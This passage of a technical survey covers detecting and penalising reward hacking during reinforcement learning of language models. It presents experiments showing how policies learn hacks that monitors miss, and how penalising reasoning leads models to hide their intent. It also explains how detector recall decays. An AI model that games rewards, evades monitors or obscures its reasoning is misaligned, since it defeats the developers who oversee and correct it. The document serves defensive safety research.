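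$$W(x,x')<\Delta U.$$

A filter designer who knows these costs can work out the reply in advance. If $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer would send in place of $x$, the probability that a spam message arrives as $x'$ is

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

A message that looks harmless becomes suspicious if the spammer could cheaply turn a lot of spam into it.

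The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each word added. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, designed to account for the spammer's changes, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

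These results assume that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. When the two sides kept responding to each other, they never reached a stable outcome, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Dritsoula (2017) notes that most games in earlier work on security have a single equilibrium in which the players randomise, which is an argument for unpredictable detection. In a training run, the software could choose at random which of several detectors scores each rollout. If one detector catches half of the exploits and another catches the other half, every exploit has a 50% chance of being flagged. Running both on every rollout would catch more, so randomising makes sense mainly when running both would take too much compute.

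### Which uses of a flag create pressure

A policy in training can adapt to the detector without intending to deceive it or having any information about it. This can happen if the training software subtracts reward from flagged rollouts. A hack that escapes the flag then earns more reward than one that is flagged, so the update makes the unflagged hack more likely.

When developers use flags to choose which runs to keep, they select for hacking that the detector misses. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs develop hacking, and that an alarm sounds in 45 of those and in 2 of the 50 healthy runs. A developer who discards every run with an alarm keeps 53, of which 5 hack. The alarm missed all five, so its recall among the surviving runs is zero, although no policy changed in response to it. This pressure is weaker than that of a penalty because the developer makes one decision per run, whereas a penalty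 can act on 256 rollouts at every step. It could still accumulate if the developer builds each new model from the survivors of the last round.

A detector whose flags are only logged creates neither pressure. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a detector using an early checkpoint of a coding model and did not update the detector afterwards. The detector tracks a compressed description of the model's internal states and was trained without model-generated examples of hacks. It still detected hacking in a later checkpoint, after reinforcement learning had increased hacking, and identified where in the response the hacking occurred.

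Such a detector can still become less accurate for ordinary reasons, as the frozen probes in *Honesty Is a Race* did when training changed the policy's activations. But training does not specifically favour the hacks the detector misses.

### The expected reward for hacking

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* offers a simple way to judge whether a penalty is large enough. In its coding environment, a response earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3.0. With a 90% accurate detector, a successful hack has an expected reward of

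$$3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8.$$

When hacking breaks out, honest attempts solve about 35% of tasks. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of them, their expected reward is

$$0.5+0.35\times 3-0.1\times 3=1.25.$$

The researchers say that 10% of correct attempts are falsely flagged, but the figure of 1.25 is right only if 10% of all honest attempts are. If only correct attempts were falsely flagged, the figure would be about 1.45. Honest work has a higher average reward in both cases.

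Suppose the detector has accuracy $a$ on both hacks and honest work, and the policy solves a share $s$ of tasks. The two expected rewards are equal when

$$3.5-3a=0.5+3s-3(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

With a 35% solve rate, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. More generally, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$, a reward $C$ for passing and a penalty $P$, honest work pays better when

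$$(r-f)\,P>(1-s)\,C.$$

When the reward and penalty are equal, recall must exceed the false-positive rate by at least 65 percentage points. The detector in the running example, with 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, exactly meets this minimum. The table applies the formula to simulated detectors with random errors and to real ones, using the accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

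| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Expected reward for a hack | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Probe, middle setting | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

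Easier tasks help because they raise the reward for honest work. The untrained policy solves 20% of the standard problems, 38% of a medium set and 49% of the easy set, which gives break-even detector accuracies of 90%, 81% and about 75%. A detector that is too inaccurate for the standard problems may therefore be good enough for the easy ones.

An average solve rate doesn't show how the policy does on the hardest tasks, which matters because the update compares attempts at the same task. With a 90% accurate detector, hacking still has the higher expected reward on any task the policy solves less than 20% of the time. On a task it never solves, a hack has an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt 0.2. A developer could set those tasks aside until the policy improves, or use a larger penalty for them.

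Even certain detection may not discourage a hack if the penalty is too small. With a penalty of 3.0, a flagged hack still earns 0.5 for compiling, the same as an honest failure. *hacktrace* (2026) found that weak penalties failed in practice. In its experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 120 steps on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and a penalty proportional to the detector's score. When the maximum penalty was 1, 30 to 39% of passing attempts were still cheating at the end. At 0.5, the share was 81% with one detector and 53% with another. Stronger penalties suppressed the shortcuts.

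*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose it when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more reward after penalties, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the developer wants. Baum argues that training can also favour biased reasoning, even when the reward never depends directly on the reasoning. In this view, better monitors help but don't remove the incentive, and more training can make the policy less safe.

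The incentive argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how often accuracy falls or by how much. It also assumes that a policy can learn monitors' errors, which depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues' experiments test this directly.

### Accuracy before training and after it

Wong and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B in three environments. The first is the `run_tests` coding environment. In the second, the model answers medical questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third, it writes short biographies, and a reward that gives double weight to detail encourages it to invent facts. Most coding and medical runs lasted 400 steps, and the biography runs lasted 200. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the tasks. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers,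 so the detectors could use only the answers or the activations behind them.

On the coding tasks, the researchers penalised responses flagged by a probe or by a judge model, Qwen3 235B. The model still learned to hack in most runs. The final policy solved slightly more problems than the starting policy with the judge, and slightly fewer with the probe. Both policies solved far fewer problems than one trained without the loophole.

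The researchers simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels to produce accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. At 70% and 90%, these detectors matched or beat real ones of the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving performance. By the calculation above, a 70% accurate detector should still leave hacking worthwhile for the model, so a match at that level may partly reflect both detectors failing. The 90% result is stronger evidence that the pattern of errors matters.

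Suppose, for example, that two detectors each catch 90% of hacks at the start, and that a caught hack earns a reward of 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5. The first detector misses hacks at random, so every form of hack has an expected reward of 0.8 and the model gains nothing by switching forms. The second always catches nine common forms and never catches a tenth. If the odds of the tenth form relative to the others grow by 5% per step, it makes up half of all hacks after 45 steps. The second detector's recall has then fallen from 90% to 50%, and the average hack earns 2.0, more than an honest attempt.

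Differences between judges before training also did not predict the results. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were 86% and 85% accurate on the validation data, with almost the same recall. After training with a penalty from each judge, the policy solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the researchers compared only four and want more tests. Letting the judge reason before it scored raised accuracy at the end of training for Qwen3 235B but lowered it for GLM 5.1.

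The researchers measured the probes' loss of accuracy by passing the same response through the trained policy and the starting policy, then comparing the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. A negative difference means the probe gives the same text a less suspicious score after training. The average difference was −0.24 for a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception.

They also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the coding environment. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, none developed hacking and the probe's scores did not drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by −0.32. A probe that closely matches the exploit can therefore work well, but its accuracy may not last in a run with a different order of tasks. Repeating the exact run that supplied the examples would usually be too expensive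 for a large model.

### Penalty or screening

A developer can also remove flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalising them, which researchers call *screening*. Suppose 16 attempts at a task include four honest passes, four hacks and eight honest failures, and the detector flags all four hacks and nothing else. Passing earns 1, and a penalty subtracts 1. Each attempt then gets the following amount in the update, relative to the average score at the task.

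| Attempt | No detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Flagged hack | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

Both methods stop the update from reinforcing the flagged hacks, but only the penalty discourages them. The penalty also has an unwanted effect on tasks without any hacking. If all 16 attempts fail and the detector wrongly flags one, the flagged attempt scores −0.94 and the others score +0.06, so the policy learns what the detector tends to flag. With screening, the remaining scores are all zero, so the policy learns nothing from the task.

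This arithmetic fits the results for probes. Screening completely prevented the drift in probe scores, but the policy still developed the kinds of hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

Screening was also unreliable with perfect labels. When the researchers removed every rollout that met their definition of a reward hack, four of ten runs still developed hacking. The definition excludes failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, so both remained in the update and training continued to reinforce overwriting. A developer who uses screening should therefore flag the suspicious action, whether or not the solution is correct.

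To compare penalties of different sizes, Wong and colleagues measured how much of the reward signal came from the detector in the first 20 steps. They divided the size of the penalty by the size of the rest of the reward:

$$\text{dominance}=\operatorname{avg}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}|+|r_{\text{correct}}|}\right).$$

Higher dominance correlated with fewer hacking runs (−0.65), but also with more drift in the probes' scores (−0.24, where a more negative score means more drift). The weakest penalties did not stop hacking at all. At the other extreme, when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, the policy stopped producing useful solutions in 40% of runs.

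A penalty therefore has to be large enough that hacking doesn't increase the policy's total reward, but not so large that the policy learns mainly to avoid the penalty. The correlation with drift is fairly weak, so a developer can't use this measure to find exactly where a penalty becomes too large. Developers need to check both the policy's solve rate and the detector's recall during the run.

### Improved designs and their limits

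The researchers then applied their findings to the medical and biography environments. They loosened the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard tasks with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, when the detector was a probe, replaced the penalty with screening. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with runs without a detector.

| Environment | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
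|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical answers | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved designs reduced hacking to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole. Performance did not drop with the judge and dropped by 1.2 points with the probe. The looser threshold raised the probe's recall from 18% to 75%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. That many false flags would overwhelm human reviewers but is acceptable for screening.

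The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking emerged during training. The test data evidently didn't represent those later hacks well. Easier tasks and screening slightly worsened this probe's results, so the recommendations don't hold in every case.

The improved biography judge was much more effective, but it prevented only part of the loss in accuracy that the loophole caused. Wikipedia supported 49% of claims from policies trained without the loophole, 11% from policies trained with the loophole and no detector, and 32% from policies trained with the loophole and the improved judge. The researchers conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

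Using easier tasks did more than delay hacking. Hacking rates on the easy coding set were nearly the same after 800 steps as after 400, and the policies that did hack solved more test problems than those trained on the standard set.

These results come from one small model and three known loopholes with fairly clear labels. A production run may contain many exploits that nobody can label as clearly, and a larger model may adapt in more complicated ways. The probes and judges also had obvious weaknesses, so better detectors might stay effective for longer. The researchers repeated each design ten times, so the comparison between designs is more reliable than any single percentage.

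### Penalising the policy's reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that reading an agent's reasoning exposes far more hacking than reading its actions alone. They also tried using the reasoning monitor as part of the reward. With too much optimization pressure from the monitor, the policy still hacked at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intent in the reasoning, so the monitor's flags became much less informative.

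A penalty on reasoning changes both what the policy does and how it explains its behaviour. If the written explanation is easier to change than the behaviour, training will change the explanation first. Baker and colleagues recommend avoiding strong pressure on written reasoning, even if this means giving up some immediate improvement in behaviour. The developer then keeps a detector that helps find flawed environments.

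Even penalties based only on final outputs could make a model's reasoning less informative, according to work by Drori and colleagues that Wong and colleagues cite. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can affect the other. A developer should therefore measure a reasoning monitor's recall even if the reward never uses the monitor. Anthropic accidentally trained on written reasoning, which shows that a policy against such training also needs technical checks.

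### Confining what flagged rollouts teach

Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, which uses flags without changing the reward. Before training, the developer adds two small sets of new parameters, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, while flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength. After training, the developer removes only the forget adapter.

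Because a flag does not lower the reward, the policy gets no extra reward for hacks that go undetected. It may keep hacking openly throughout training, but this habit is meant to disappear when the developer removes the forget adapter. The software also trains the policy with only the retain adapter switched on, preferably in an environment without loopholes, so that the final model works without the forget adapter.

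*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that solved number puzzles by writing code. The environment had three kinds of hack, and the detector caught every instance of one kind and none of the other two. The results below compare the final policies.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| No detector | Detectable hacks on most attempts |
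| Penalty for flagged hacks | No detectable hacks, but undetected hacks on about 26% of attempts |
| Both adapters, but flags ignored | Hacks on about 22% of attempts |
| GRAFT | Almost no hacks of any kind |

With the penalty, the detector caught effectively none of the final policy's hacks. A developer who looked only at its flags would have concluded that hacking had stopped. With GRAFT, up to 38% of attempts contained detectable hacks before the removal. Afterwards, the policy's solve rate in a version without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The researchers ran GRAFT with eight seeds and the other methods with three.

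The researchers repeated the comparison in six simple environments with a model of 135 million parameters. Policies trained with penalties or screening had hacks that were almost entirely undetectable, while GRAFT produced the least hacking overall. These environments had no separate loophole-free version, so the researchers trained the retain adapter in the same environment with a penalty on flagged hacks. GRAFT was therefore under some pressure from the detector.

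A supervised experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, but the method was given labels for only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the model trained with this method cheated on none of 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings each cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had low rates of hacking, and the differences between them were not clear. The researchers trained only one model per method.

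It is unclear why removing one adapter also removes hacks that the detector never flagged. Once a policy earns reward from detectable hacks, training may do little to push it toward others. The forget adapter may also learn features that all the hacks share, so undetected hacks change the retain adapter less. The first explanation fits the number puzzles, but it can't explain the supervised experiment, because the recordings were fixed in advance. The researchers say they have limited evidence for the other mechanisms.

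GRAFT also has practical drawbacks. If nearly every attempt becomes a hack, the policy has few honest solutions to learn from. Some useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Without the extra training of the retain adapter, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six simple environments. The model still carries out hacks during training, so GRAFT is a poor choice for behaviour that could harm outside systems. Developers who use it should plot hacking with the forget adapter switched off, because the ordinary training curve will include hacks that the final model may not keep.

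The experiments used simple rule-based detectors, in environments the researchers chose because penalties failed there. They don't show how often penalties fail in production, or whether GRAFT works as well with a language model as the judge. But they are a reason to test GRAFT before choosing a large penalty.

### Checking for a failing detector

A falling flag rate can mean that the policy has stopped hacking or that the detector has stopped recognising hacks, and the training log may not show which. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this limit. If every answer the grader accepts is correct in one run and some accepted answers are wrong in another, but both logs contain exactly the same answers and scores, any method that uses only those logs must raise alarms equally often in both runs. The developer needs information from outside the logs, such as stricter tests or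 a person who checks the answers.

One way to check whether the main detector's recall is falling is to use a second detector that plays no part in the update or in the choice of runs. Suppose the second detector finds 40 hacks early in a run, all confirmed by people, and the main detector flagged 34 of them. The main detector's estimated recall is then 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71 to 93%. If it flags only 18 of 40 hacks found the same way later in the run, its estimated recall is 45%, with an interval of 31 to 60%, which is strong evidence of a decline.

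The second detector should work differently from the first. In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. A held-out language model with a similar prompt would therefore be less independent than it seems. Hidden tests, a check of file changes or a detector based on activations would probably share fewer errors with the first detector.

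People labelling new rollouts by hand can find hacks that every automatic detector misses. Early in a run, when hacking is rare, a random sample of unflagged rollouts has to be very large to include a hack. But when a detector has failed under a penalty, the hacks it misses may be common enough for a small sample to include one. In Ward and colleagues' number puzzles, the penalised policy hacked undetected on about 26% of attempts, so ten random attempts would have included at least one such hack 95% of the time. If only 2% of attempts were undetected hacks, a reviewer would need to read 149 for the same chance. It makes sense to read a small random sample at regular intervals and a larger one whenever the flag rate drops sharply.

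Reviewers should assign these labels without seeing the detector's score, since it could influence their judgement. The labels should also come from recent rollouts. A detector that does well on a test set from step 20 may miss many hacks at step 300, as the biography probe's drop in recall from 68% to about 30% suggests.

A quicker test for probes is to store a set of confirmed hacks, pass them through each new checkpoint and measure how many the probe still flags. This test revealed the probe's decline in the run by Wong and colleagues where hacking never took hold but the policy's representations drifted. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start and almost none by step 400. That looked like an improvement because all those flags were false, but the probe's recall on stored hacks from earlier runs had fallen from 89% to 48%.

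With 200 stored hacks, a measured recall of 89% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a fall below 80% would be a clear warning. Testing the detector on these hacks every 20 steps means reading 200 stored responses for every 5,120 new rollouts, or about 4%.

Stored text is much less useful for checking a judge that doesn't change, because the judge will give the same response about the same score at step 20 and step 400. Testing such a judge requires new hacks from the current policy. A developer can have each checkpoint attempt tasks with planted exploits like Efroni's and count how many uses of those exploits the judge flags. The developer must leave these attempts out of the training updates, or the test will train the policy to exploit the planted flaws.
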